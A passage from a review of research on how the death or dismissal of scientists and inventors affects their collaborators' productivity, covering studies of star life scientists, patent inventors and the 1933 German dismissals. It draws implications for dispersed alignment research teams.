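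Oettl's *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012) builds on the same approach but adds helpfulness to the definition of a star. Oettl inferred how helpful immunologists were from the acknowledgements in which other scientists thanked them. This addition is sensible because someone who finds the flaw in a colleague's draft may contribute more than the fifth author, and a count of joint papers misses that contribution. Members of a small team give each other similar help when they read one another's half-finished ideas. However, a critic who helps everyone equally has general human capital rather than anything specific to a team.

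Differences among the coauthors matter more for understanding dispersal than the average loss does. About 28% of the coauthors had no other collaborator on the elite list, and their output fell by 15.3%, compared with 7.4% for those who had at least one. Coauthors who were already members of the National Academy of Sciences or held one of two very prestigious awards had no loss on average. The loss was largest for people early in their careers and was not detectable among those who had received their degrees more than 25 years before. A young researcher with one excellent colleague is apparently much more exposed than an established one with several, and small research fields may have many such young researchers.

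After the deaths of the 136 stars whose colleagues could have anticipated the loss, coauthors' output fell by only 3.7%, about half the decline after sudden deaths, and their output of papers written without the star did not fall. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors, and quite possibly the dying scientists themselves, adjusted in advance. They might have handed over unfinished work or looked for new partners early. However, the estimates for sudden and expected deaths are uncertain enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. A long illness can also reduce a star's contribution before death, so some of the loss may fall in years that the study treats as normal.

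### The field without its leader

When an eminent scientist dies, the field can lose something without any of its members noticing, and it can also gain from people the scientist never met. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

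To measure how a scientist's death affected a field, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin first had to define the field's boundaries. Departments are too broad, and a field defined by who cites or works with whom would depend on relationships that the death might change. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (working paper, 2015, revised 2018) explains how they used PubMed's "related articles" function instead, which compares papers' subject terms, titles and abstracts and ignores citations and coauthorship.

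They started from the papers each star published as last author, and so as head of the laboratory, in the final five years of life. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz published 12 such papers before he died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. One, from 1998, described how the activity of yeast genes changes when the cells form spores. PubMed returned 72 related articles, some older and some newer, by Herskowitz's collaborators and people he may never have met. These articles make up one subfield, and his other 11 papers define 11 more.

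The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields. These were small, with about 76 articles on average up to the year of the star's death, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no articles. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by living stars, choosing papers from the same journal and year as those of the stars who died, with similar numbers of authors and citations.

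They then counted the articles published in each subfield every year, leaving out the star's own. An article counted as the work of collaborators if any of its identified authors had ever written a paper with the star. About 11% of articles met this definition before the star's death.

| Articles in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
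| All | +5.2% (not statistically significant at the 5% level) |

These figures come from the 2018 revision of the working paper. The abstract of the published article gives no percentage, only the statement that the flow of articles by people outside the star's circle "increases markedly". The three numbers are consistent, since a fall of 20.7% in 11% of the articles removes about 2% of the total, while a rise of 8.6% in the other 89% adds nearly 8%, so the subfield grows by a little over 5%. As in the coauthor study, both effects grew over time, and the newcomers' additional articles took about five years to fully offset the collaborators' missing ones.

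Collaborators' articles in these subfields fell by far more than the roughly 8% drop in coauthors' total output found in the earlier study. The samples differ, but much of the gap is probably due to collaborators who kept publishing on other topics. The subfield loses their contributions even though they are still working. The same could happen in alignment research if former members of a team stayed productive but moved to whatever work their new employers needed.

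### Outsiders and their papers

The newcomers added highly cited work. The number of articles by non-collaborators among the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by about 26%. The number in the bottom half for citations did not increase.

Azoulay and colleagues measured how much of each author's previous work lay in the subfield and found that the growth came mainly from people who had done little or nothing there before, rather than from the star's old rivals. Most of these entrants were experienced scientists who had worked on other subjects. They wrote about the subfield's central questions but cited newer research, mostly from outside the subfield. The largest increase was in articles that did not cite the star.

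The outsiders had never collaborated with the star and presumably lacked most of what the star's circle had learned together, yet they made influential contributions to the same problems. This is probably the best evidence in either study against the view that a group's private knowledge is essential to its field. If the old group's unwritten knowledge had been essential, its loss should have held the newcomers back.

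However, the entrants mostly relied on other sources, so they may have replaced the old group's knowledge without recovering it. Suppose the star's collaborators knew from experience that a certain type of experiment gives misleading results. Newcomers with different methods might never need to know that, or they might repeat the mistake for years and be widely cited for it. Citation counts can't distinguish between these cases. Azoulay and colleagues found that the new articles tended not to overturn earlier work, which makes the second case less likely but doesn't rule it out.

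*Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that a star's death often rejuvenates a research field. That is accurate for the subfield, but science as a whole gained less. The entrants' total output did not increase, so their articles in the star's subfield replaced articles they would have written elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether the exchange was worthwhile, because that would require knowing the value of the work the entrants gave up. They suggest that stars may stay in charge of their fields a bit too long, but don't claim that stars are bad for science.

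### What kept outsiders away

The data offer little evidence that powerful scientists block newcomers by controlling grants and journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to compete with someone so eminent. Consistent with this, entry increased by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the death of a star with fewer.

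In subfields that had lost one of these highly cited stars, entry rose by about 22% where the articles were relatively varied, but by only 7% where they were all very similar to the star's own paper. It rose by 14% where few of the researchers' coauthors worked with each other, and by 7% where they formed a tight clique. The stars' surviving collaborators may also have affected entry. It did not increase where unusually many of them had recently sat on NIH review panels, but this estimate is imprecise and covers only 1,552 subfields.

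These comparisons are suggestive at best. A scientist's death is a natural experiment, but chance did not determine which subfields were varied and which were uniform, and Azoulay and colleagues describe the results as correlations. They report that the differences between more and less coherent subfields are not statistically significant, although the differences are in the same direction on all three of their measures of coherence.

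The pattern complicates the case for keeping teams together. A tight group with shared methods and a private shorthand probably has more team-specific capital than a loose one, but outsiders may also find it harder to join or replace. If it breaks up, the field may therefore lose more and wait longer for newcomers. Such a group may also discourage good outsiders while it lasts, so some of its apparent value may come from a lack of competition.

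### Does alignment have outsiders?

A subfield of biology can survive the loss of its leading figures because researchers from neighbouring subfields can move into it. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and a researcher who has spent ten years on the genes of one organism can often apply the same techniques to another. When a leading scientist dies, the neighbouring subfields keep their staff, equipment and grants, and can easily spare a few people. The outsiders in the study could have come from these subfields.

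For alignment research, the answer depends on who counts as an outsider. If only other alignment teams count, there may not be enough of them, and anything that breaks up one team may break up the others at the same time. The pool is much bigger if it includes everyone who knows how to train and test a large model. Most of these people already have the general human capital the work requires, but they would still need a reason to move, someone to pay them, and enough familiarity with alignment problems to choose useful ones.

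Access could be a bigger obstacle than talent for outsiders entering alignment research. Outsiders in the life sciences could usually start with an existing laboratory and an ordinary grant application, but studying an unreleased frontier model requires permission from the company that owns it. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and they expect the rules of access to favour insiders where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment. Alignment research that depends on companies' own models looks like such a field. More theoretical work, which needs little equipment, may be easier to enter.

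Newcomers took about five years to make up for the drop in the collaborators' articles. That delay is tolerable for most questions about yeast, but it would be too long if teams dispersed during a pause of only a year or two and their work was needed by the end of it.

Outsiders seem to have entered life science fields because a star scientist they had been unwilling to challenge was gone. When a team disperses while its leader is still alive, the leader usually takes another job and keeps publishing, so the field loses what the team could do together and outsiders don't get the same opening.

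## Deaths of patent inventors

Unlike the star scientists, the inventors whose deaths Jaravel and colleagues studied were mostly ordinary, averaging 2.5 patent applications each. Even so, eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents than they otherwise would have.

Jaravel and colleagues attribute most of this loss to team-specific capital, and not to one person's ideas as in the star study.

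### The inventors and their partners

Jaravel and colleagues linked American patents to federal tax records, which show each inventor's earnings and employer. Among more than 750,000 inventors, they analysed 4,714 who died at 60 or younger. They compared these inventors' 14,150 surviving co-inventors (anyone who had ever shared a patent with them) to the 13,350 co-inventors of matched inventors who did not die. Before the deaths, both groups earned about $177,000 a year on average, and their earnings and citations had followed similar trends.

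Jaravel and colleagues calculated citation-weighted patents by taking the patents an inventor applied for in a given year, dividing each patent's citations by the number of inventors named on it, and adding up the results. For example, each of the three inventors on a patent with 12 citations is credited with 4. Earnings are a useful second measure because they can reflect work that never leads to a patent, although they also depend on what employers are willing to pay.

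Tax records don't give the cause of death, so colleagues may have expected some of the deaths. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2017, *Online Appendix to “Team-Specific Capital and Innovation”*) checked whether this affected the results by leaving out survivors whose partner had ever claimed a tax deduction for high medical costs. Without them, the average loss of yearly earnings rose from $3,873 to $4,301, which makes sense if a sick partner contributes less even before dying.

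### Why the gap opened slowly

The $3,873 loss is an average over all the years after a death. By the eighth year the loss had reached about $7,000, roughly 80% of it in wages. Survivors earned about $2,100 a year less than the comparison group in the first four years and about $5,000 a year less after that. Jaravel and colleagues found much the same pattern when they followed one set of inventors for twelve years, so changes in the sample don't explain why the loss grew.

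An inventor's productivity might fall immediately when her collaborator dies, even if her patenting falls later. Suppose she starts one project a year and each takes three years to produce a patent application. The death makes her next projects less likely to succeed, but for three years she mostly files patents from projects already under way. Income from earlier inventions also continues for a while. Jaravel and colleagues describe this as a success rate that falls immediately from λ to sλ, where s is less than 1, with gradual effects on patents and pay.

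If this explanation is right, the gap should open more slowly in fields where inventing takes longer. To test this, the study sorted inventors into 37 technology categories and measured the pace of each by the average time before later patents cited earlier ones. In the slower half of the categories, the additional long-run loss was 55% larger for earnings and 38% larger for patents. In the faster categories, the loss was much less gradual but still lasted. Many alignment projects take months rather than years, so any loss from dispersal would probably show up sooner than it did among inventors.

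The delay explains why the loss starts small but not why it persists. A lasting loss would make sense if partners need years of experience together rather than just a good match, but Jaravel and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because slow projects blur the timing under either one. The same problem weakens an argument from the star study, where the slow, lasting decline seemed to count against team-specific capital. The similar timing among inventors, for whom there is better evidence of such capital, suggests that the shape of the decline is weak evidence of its cause.

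The year-by-year estimates are also noisy. For citations, Jaravel and colleagues could not rule out that the loss was the same in every year after the death.

### Coworkers, distant contacts and separate employers

An inventor's death can disrupt a whole laboratory, which would reduce the output even of people who had never worked closely with the inventor. Jaravel and colleagues therefore looked at coworkers who had never shared a patent with the inventor, in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees. They also looked at "second-degree connections", people who had shared a patent with one of the inventor's partners but not with the inventor. They excluded any second-degree connections who had ever worked for the same employer or lived in the same area as the inventor, so that those who remained had probably never met the inventor.

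| People affected by the death | Change in yearly earnings | Change in yearly patents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct co-inventors | −$3,873 | −8.7% |
| Coworkers who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor | +$207 | +2.5% |
| Second-degree connections | −$159 | −0.3% |
| Direct co-inventors, where one partner worked at a university and the other in the private sector | −$3,420 | −10.3% |

The changes in the middle two rows are not statistically significant at the 5% level. However, coworkers did receive slightly more citations after the death and became slightly more likely to have a job. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the coworkers may have gained resources or a better chance of promotion. Losing a coworker therefore seems harmless on average, and losing a collaborator's collaborator makes little difference.

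In the last row, one partner worked for a university and the other for a company, so they clearly had different employers. The survivors in these pairs still lost about as much as everyone else, which suggests that the loss was not limited to firm-specific capital.

Jaravel and colleagues also compared pairs who had worked for different employers throughout the three years before the death with pairs who had the same employer. When the employers were different, the survivors' patents fell by about 7%, but their wages hardly changed. When the employer was the same, patents fell by about 12% and wages by about $4,100. The difference in patents could be due to chance, but the difference in wages is too large for that. Perhaps an employer pays extra for a productive partnership only when it employs both partners. Whatever the reason, the patents are better evidence of team-specific capital than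 the wages are.

Partnerships can also continue when people change employers. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and at the other patents their members applied for between 1997 and 2007. About 30% of these other patents included at least one other member of the same team. Among those that belonged to a different company or institution, the figure was still about 22%. So six researchers who leave for six employers may be able to keep some of their partnerships if their employers allow it.

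### Partners of equal and unequal earnings

Jaravel and colleagues tested whether the average loss came from a few brilliant inventors whose junior colleagues depended on them. They divided inventors into quarters by their earnings three years before the death, then estimated the change in survivors' yearly earnings for each combination of the deceased's quarter and the survivor's.

| Earnings of the inventor who died | Survivor in lowest quarter | Survivor in second quarter | Survivor in third quarter | Survivor in top quarter |
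|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −$2,652 | −$1,301 | +$1,298 | +$902 |
| Second quarter | −$3,573 | −$2,798* | −$810 | −$1,308 |
| Third quarter | −$5,656* | −$4,151* | −$3,243* | −$2,939 |
| Top quarter | −$6,566 | −$5,132* | −$4,853 | −$7,037* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Survivors who had been in the same quarter as their partner lost between about $2,700 and $7,000 a year, although the estimate for the lowest quarter could be due to chance. Senior inventors' help to junior ones can't explain these losses, because neither partner was clearly senior.

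Losses still varied with the seniority of the inventor who died. Survivors in the lowest quarter lost more than twice as much when their partner had been in the top quarter as when their partner had also been in the lowest. When the inventor who died ranked among the most cited 2%, co-inventors lost about $12,200 a year and 15% of their patents.

Losing a partner from a lower quarter had no statistically significant effect on anyone's earnings. Under a simple account of team-specific capital, both partners should be worse off without each other. Junior inventors may be easier to replace than senior ones, or they may be paid more than they could earn without a senior partner. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that senior partners lost nothing. For survivors in the top quarter whose partner had been in the third, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $8,000 to a gain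 of about $2,100.

If the same pattern holds in alignment research, dispersing a team would hurt its junior members most, and a survey of how its senior members were doing would underestimate the damage.

### Closer partners lost more

The median pair of co-inventors in the study had one joint patent, which they had applied for about six years before one of them died. It would be surprising if losing such a distant colleague reduced an inventor's patents by 9%, so much of the average loss must come from a minority of closer pairs.

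Jaravel and colleagues measured closeness in several ways, including the share of a survivor's patents that were co-invented with the partner who died. This share ranged from a few percent to 100%, and at least a quarter of survivors had never patented without that partner. Each additional percentage point increased the survivor's yearly loss of earnings by about $75, so an increase of one standard deviation (38 points) added about $2,800, nearly three quarters of the average loss.

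Each extra year between a pair's first and last joint patent applications added about $1,060 to the survivor's loss, while each year that had passed since the last one reduced it by about $450. With these measures held constant, the number of joint patents made no measurable difference. The loss also depended on how much of the survivor's own work relied on the partner.

Closer partners' larger losses could still reflect person-specific capital if irreplaceable people tend to have close partners. But many of the dead inventors had several surviving partners, so Jaravel and colleagues could compare people who had lost the same person. The closer partners again lost more, by similar amounts. The inventor's general brilliance was the same for all of them, so it can't explain the difference, although close partners may have had more access to it.

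They also recalculated the survivors' patents without those shared with the dead inventor. All patents together had fallen by 8.7%, but these other patents fell by only 3.0%. Simple arithmetic shows how the loss divides. Suppose a survivor would otherwise have applied for 100 patents, x of them with the dead partner. All x disappear, and the rest shrink by 3%:

x + 0.03 × (100 − x) = 8.7

This gives x ≈ 5.9. So of the roughly 9 missing patents, 6 would have been joint work and 3 would not.

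Survivors did not replace the 6 joint patents they lost when a partner died. The loss of those patents is little evidence by itself, since nobody can start a new project with a dead partner. But if other inventors had been equally good partners, the survivors would have applied for about 6 more patents with them or alone, and they applied for 3 fewer. They also did not gain significantly more new co-inventors than the comparison group did.

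Jaravel and colleagues report that the loss of earnings was about 10% larger when the overlap among the survivors' patents was one standard deviation greater, but the detailed results in their appendix show that the additional loss of patents was only about 1%. This weakens the suggestion that breaking several ties at once does disproportionate harm to a team's inventions.

Another test concerned inventors who bring others together. Suppose Ana has patented separately with Ben and with Chloe, who have never patented with each other, and then all three apply for a patent together. The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that trust in such a group rests on the person in Ana's position. Survivors' yearly earnings fell by about $3,750 after the death of someone in Ben's or Chloe's position, and by about $800 more than that after the death of someone in Ana's. When a research team disperses,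 the person in Ana's position is still alive and could presumably still vouch for one former colleague to another.

### Good matches or years of experience

How long a loss lasts depends on whether good partners are found or made. Jaravel and colleagues express the two possibilities in one equation:

value of a partnership = quality of the match + (gain per year × years since it began) + effects of career stage + chance

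The gain per year is zero if the match is all that matters, and positive if partners improve with experience.

Jaravel and colleagues counted the inventors in each survivor's technical field who worked for the same employer in the same area. Survivors with more of these potential partners found new co-inventors faster, but they lost just as much in earnings and patents. This suggests that a new partner doesn't quickly replace an old one, since these survivors should have lost less if finding a match were the difficulty.

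However, the measure is seriously limited because the count was only one inventor for at least three quarters of survivors, so the comparison depends heavily on a few large research sites. Counting inventors with any employer in the area gives a median of five, and Jaravel and colleagues obtained similar results with a related measure of how concentrated inventors were. But if only one person in a thousand is an excellent match, choosing from twenty local inventors instead of five would hardly help. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that adequate partners are common and interchangeable, but it doesn't rule out rare, excellent matches.

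To test the experience account, Jaravel and colleagues used the number of years from a pair's first joint patent application to the death. They did not use the length of the actual collaboration, because people who suit each other tend to work together for longer. Each additional year was associated with a further loss of $983 in yearly earnings, so for four years:

4 × $983 ≈ $3,930

The average loss was $3,873, so four more years of partnership roughly doubled it. By the same calculation, four more years increased the fall in patents from about 9% to about 17%. The effect of an extra year showed no sign of shrinking as partnerships got older, at least over the range of years in the data. The estimate of the added loss from four extra years is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $1,100 to $6,800.

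The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier measures of closeness. In those, the loss was larger when more time separated a pair's first and last joint patents, and smaller when more time had passed between the last joint patent and the death. The median pair had only one joint patent, so a longer time from that patent to the death should mean a smaller loss. The two analyses adjust for different characteristics of the survivors, which may explain the conflict. Still, the result does not establish that a partnership gains value every year whether or not the partners are working together.

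Jaravel and colleagues say that their tests of where team-specific capital comes from are not causal, because the length of a partnership was not random, even though the deaths were close to random. Partners who met young, for example, may think alike because they trained at the same university. The appendix describes an ideal experiment, in which researchers would assign inventors to teams at random, separate the teams after randomly chosen periods, and see whether the older teams lost more. In the radio experiments, researchers assigned and separated people at random but gave them all the same short training, so the results can't show whether older teams lose more.

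The evidence suggests, though not decisively, that a collaboration's value comes more from the partners' experience of working together than from how well matched they are. If so, a matching service for displaced alignment researchers would find them new colleagues sooner but restore little of what they had lost, and keeping existing partners together would be more useful.

### The ages of the partners

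Older partners have fewer working years left to benefit from learning how someone else works. Jaravel and colleagues found that each year since the first joint patent added less to the survivor's loss if the survivor was older when the partnership began. Starting ten years later reduced the amount each year added by about $580, more than half of the $983. They interpret this as evidence that people deliberately invest in a partnership when they expect it to last, since learning simply from working side by side should happen at any age. But a survivor who started late is also closer to retirement and may have less income left to lose.

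Survivors also lost more earnings when their teams had more varied ages, while variation in pay and citations had no significant separate effect on earnings. Jaravel and colleagues think trust may be harder to establish between dissimilar people and therefore harder to replace. The analysis adjusts for the partners' relative earnings, so the older partner's seniority is unlikely to explain all of the additional loss.

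Jaravel and colleagues found no significant difference in lost earnings between younger and older surviving inventors, whereas among the coauthors of star scientists, the youngest lost the most. The oldest quarter of inventors were more likely than the youngest to stop earning wages, perhaps because some retired. In the comparison group, inventors under about 45 added roughly twice as many new co-inventors as older ones, which suggests that younger inventors can replace lost collaborators more easily. This may offset the greater harm of losing a partner early in a career.

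### Why closeness mattered less among star scientists

Among the star scientists' coauthors, by contrast, closeness to the star made no clear difference. Most of their loss was in papers written without the star, whereas only about a third of the inventors' loss was in patents without the dead partner.

Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the benefits an exceptional person brings to others may not depend much on how closely they work together. A former coauthor can pick up a star's idea in a conversation at a conference, but the ability to complete a difficult project with a particular partner is useful only when both people work on it. So coauthors who had not worked with a star for years could still lose a source of ideas when the star died, while inventors whose collaborators died mainly lost the joint projects they would have done next.

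The two studies also measure closeness differently. Azoulay and colleagues counted joint papers. Among inventors too, the number of joint patents had no separate effect once other measures were held constant. An inventor who has never patented without her partner may be unable to manage alone, whereas a professor who wrote only ten of two hundred papers with a coauthor can.

Inventor lists probably show who worked together more accurately than author lists do, because a court can invalidate a patent that omits an inventor, and no such rule applies to scientific papers. The inventor study also covers more than twice as many survivors. Closeness may therefore matter in both settings but be easier to detect among inventors.

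The inventor study is the better guide to the effects of dispersal. Former colleagues can still read whatever a leading alignment researcher publishes, but the projects they would have done together are much harder to carry out.

### Later studies of inventor deaths

In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis using the complete careers of more than 150,000 inventors in Germany. They identified 845 who had died unexpectedly at 60 or younger after working full-time in the preceding months. Their collaborators became moderately less productive overall, in line with the American result. In *Inventor Teams, Invention Quality, and Occupational Contexts*, an early draft covering 799 deaths, Dorner, Gaessler and colleagues (2019) estimated that collaborators' yearly patents fell by about 5% and did not recover over the next five years.

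Surprisingly, Poege and colleagues found no fall in productivity among collaborators who had worked for the same employer as the inventor who died. These collaborators were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

Their explanation is that a death gives the remaining collaborators more bargaining power. The employer wants the project to continue, and finding and training an outsider would take time, so the collaborators can ask for more money, staff or freedom. An inventor might produce two fewer patents over several years because she lost her partner, but two more because she got a larger budget. Her output wouldn't change, and a researcher who looked only at patents would wrongly conclude that her partner had been easy to replace.

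The promotions came soon after the death, before any change in productivity, so they were not rewards for better work. They were also more likely when the dead inventor had held a senior position. This fits the idea that employers were filling a gap, but it doesn't show that extra resources kept productivity from falling.

In the United States, by contrast, Jaravel and colleagues estimated a larger fall in patents among partners who had the same employer as the inventor who died than among those who had a different one. The countries' labour markets may differ, or one of the results may be due to chance, as the German study has far fewer deaths. The German papers also differ on timing. Dorner and colleagues reported that productivity fell in the year of the death, while in the later version the loss appears only after the effects on promotion have faded.

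Some partners may be particularly hard to replace because of what they know. Bernstein and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Dorner and colleagues, found that co-inventors' output fell by about 26% when an immigrant inventor in the United States died, compared with about 10% when a US-born inventor died. Bernstein and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immigrants' distinctive backgrounds. That seems more like person-specific capital, which a team can still use if its members stay in contact.

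Jäger and Heining (2019) studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of German workers in all kinds of jobs. When a highly skilled worker died, wages rose for coworkers in the same occupation and fell for those in other occupations. Apparently, people who do the same job can replace each other, while people who do different jobs depend on each other. The members of a small alignment team with one theorist, one engineer and one person who runs the experiments would mostly depend on each other in this way.

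Poege and colleagues also question whether "team-specific capital" is the right name. They would rather call it collaborator-specific, because it still exists after a team dissolves. Former collaborators often continue to exchange ideas, even between firms, so they are unsure how much of it is lost when someone merely changes employer. But a dispersed team would probably miss out on the compensation that Poege and colleagues describe. The collaborators in Germany could bargain because their employer wanted the work to go on, and an employer that has disbanded a whole team or paused its project has no such need.

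## Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany and mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

Most of the scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed from German universities in 1933 emigrated and kept working. Their collaborators in Germany lost them almost as completely as the inventors lost partners who died, but science did not lose what they knew. About sixty years later, many mathematicians left the former Soviet Union by choice. Both cases resemble the dispersal of a team more closely than a death does.

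### The dismissals

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. It removed political opponents and "non-Aryans", including anyone with a Jewish grandparent, from public employment, including university posts. The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it, but the Reich citizenship laws of 1935 ended these exemptions. About 15% of university researchers lost their posts in 1933 and 1934.

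Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, treated the dismissals as a natural experiment because the government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics rather than for how well their collaborations were going. Many scientists probably did not know that a colleague had a Jewish grandparent. Waldinger used printed lecture lists to reconstruct the staff of the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at all 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938, and matched the names with papers in leading journals.

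Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, even within one university. Göttingen lost 9 of its 21 physicists and 10 of its 17 mathematicians, but none of its 17 chemists.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in early 1933 | 287 | 466 | 224 |
| Dismissed in 1933 and 1934 | 39 (13.6%) | 61 (13.1%) | 41 (18.3%) |
| Their share of all papers, 1925–1932 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
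| Their share of all citations to those papers | 39.4% | 19.0% | 46.8% |
| Papers with a coauthor on the faculty of any German university | 10.6% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| Papers with a coauthor on the faculty of the same university | 4.2% | 5.1% | 2.7% |

The dismissed physicists and mathematicians, who included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, had influence far out of proportion to their numbers. If working near excellent people makes a scientist more productive, those who stayed in the worst-hit departments should have become much less productive.

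### Colleagues in the same department

Waldinger found no clear effect of losing colleagues, even especially good ones, on the publications of the scientists who remained. He compared the change in output among scientists who stayed in departments with dismissals to the change in departments without any. The result was the same when he left out the turbulent years 1933 and 1934, and when he counted only people in the same specialisation as colleagues, which reduced the average group to 3.5 people. It was also the same for theoretical physicists, who could not have benefited from taking over a dismissed colleague's laboratory.

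Waldinger considered an average physics department that loses one Nobel laureate, to show how small any effect must be. He concluded with 95% confidence that the loss would reduce each remaining physicist's output by at most 0.0017 papers a year, from an average of about 0.5. But this figure covers only the fall in the group's average quality. The department would also be one member smaller, which he estimated would reduce each physicist's output by 0.025 papers a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.062 to a rise of about 0.012. A physicist could therefore have lost as much as 12% of her output for each colleague who left. In chemistry, the same calculation allows a loss of only about 2% per colleague, so the finding of no effect is more secure there.

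Another weakness of the physics data is that they omit the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, a central journal of the period. Werner Heisenberg published his uncertainty principle there in 1927, and the journal printed about 700 papers in 1930. Waldinger had to leave it out because the database he used does not contain its articles after 1927, so his count of physicists' papers misses much of what they wrote.

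Even so, it makes sense that department colleagues mattered little. As the table shows, only about 4% of physics papers and 5% of chemistry papers had a coauthor on the same university's faculty. Established scientists exchanged ideas with people elsewhere through letters, conferences and visits. In the summer of 1922, for example, physicists from all over Europe gathered in Göttingen to hear Niels Bohr lecture for two weeks. The result also agrees with the finding that when an inventor died, coworkers who had never shared a patent with that person showed no losses.

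Students depended more on the people around them. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka 小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of Waldinger's research, cites another of his studies, which found that the expulsion of excellent mathematicians seriously harmed the later careers of their departments' doctoral students. In a further version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger attributes this to young researchers not yet belonging to a professional network outside their university. If he is right, the junior members of a dispersed alignment team would again be the most vulnerable.

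More recent evidence suggests that Waldinger's groups may still have been too broad. In *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, Bosquet, Combes and colleagues studied French academics whose location depended on a national contest. When they defined groups by specialisation, gender and age, they found that colleagues raised one another's output even without writing papers together. Men benefited a lot from other men, and the effect was half as large for every other combination. An average over a whole department could easily hide an effect that varies so much with who the colleagues are.

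### Coauthors

Losing a coauthor had a much larger effect. Waldinger estimates that losing one of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

These estimates come from his working papers. A July 2008 draft, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, gives 12.5% for physics, where the 2009 version gives 13%, and the same 16.5% for chemistry. The abstract of the published article, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reports only the results for local colleagues. Onozuka discusses the published estimates for departments and specialisations but mentions none for coauthors. The coauthor analysis therefore seems to have been dropped before publication. Authors cut sections for many reasons, including length, so this doesn't prove the result was wrong, but it has probably had less scrutiny than the rest.

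Waldinger counted two scientists as coauthors if both held faculty posts in Germany and they had written a paper together between 1928 and 1932. He could not study coauthors in mathematics, because only one mathematician who stayed in Germany had lost one. Few of the physicists and chemists who stayed can have lost coauthors either, because few papers had two authors on German faculties.

How much a scientist's productivity fell depended on how good the missing coauthor was. The number of coauthors lost made no measurable difference once Waldinger accounted for their quality. He sees this as evidence against grief as the explanation, since people presumably also mourn losing friends who are weaker scientists.

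Scientists' output fell when the government dismissed someone they had written a paper with between 1929 and 1932, but not when their last joint paper was from 1924 to 1928, as one would expect if the lost value lay in an active partnership. In the study of star life scientists, by contrast, coauthors who had not worked with the star for years lost almost as much output as recent ones.

The number of papers written without the dismissed coauthor also fell, as it did among the coauthors of stars who died. Waldinger concludes that coauthors had helped each other beyond their joint projects, for example by discussing work they never meant to publish together.

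Waldinger's graphs also show a recovery, which the studies of deaths did not find. Physicists who had lost a prolific coauthor published less for some years and then returned to their earlier level. Chemists also recovered towards the end of the period, but their output had been slipping slightly before 1933, so some of their apparent loss may have had other causes. The graphs plot simple averages for groups that may have been small, and he did not estimate the speed of the recovery.

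If the recovery is real, the total loss was modest. A loss averaging 13% a year from 1934 to 1938 adds up to about two thirds of a year's work per physicist. If it had continued at that rate for another twenty years, the total would have been more than three years' work.

### What persecution did besides separating people

Dictatorship could have changed scientists' output in many ways unrelated to the loss of colleagues. Such changes could bias Waldinger's results only if they were concentrated among scientists who had lost colleagues, so a general decline in the standing of German journals, for example, would not bias them.

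He looked for several such changes between departments. Scientists who stayed in departments with many dismissals were no more likely than other scientists to be promoted, or to have signed a public declaration of loyalty to Hitler in November 1933, which might have brought them favours. He also compared who held research grants in 1928–29 and in 1937–38. The damaged departments did not receive extra grants to make up for their losses, and physicists who had lost excellent colleagues became less likely to hold a grant.

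These checks give good support to the finding about departments. Most of the remaining problems, such as heavier teaching, would have made the scientists who stayed less productive, and Waldinger found no such fall. Support for the finding about coauthors is much weaker. A chemist who had published with a Jewish colleague may have attracted suspicion when others in his department did not, or lost an influential friend who used to recommend him for grants. Either would reduce his output, including the papers he wrote without the dismissed coauthor, and this drop would be included in the estimated effect of losing a collaborator. The war does not distort the estimate, because the data end in 1938.

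The separation was unusually complete. Most of the dismissed scientists left Germany at once and almost stopped working with colleagues who stayed. The few dismissed scientists who remained could no longer use university laboratories, and most of them died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Alignment researchers who take jobs with different companies can still meet socially, even if confidentiality rules limit what they can discuss.

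The scientists who stayed also had an easier time than members of a dispersed team would, because they kept their jobs, their equipment and most of their other collaborators. Their dismissed colleagues lost all of these at once. When a whole team disperses, every member is in some respects in the émigrés' position, but Waldinger's estimates don't measure how much less the émigrés produced without their old coauthors.

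### Losing people and losing buildings

During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed many of the buildings in which German scientists had worked. This gave Waldinger a second shock to set beside the dismissals. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how each of them affected the output of whole departments:

| A department lost | Immediate fall in output | Long-run effect |
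|---|---|---|
| 10% of its human capital | 0.2 standard deviations | Output stayed lower |
| 10% of its physical capital | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

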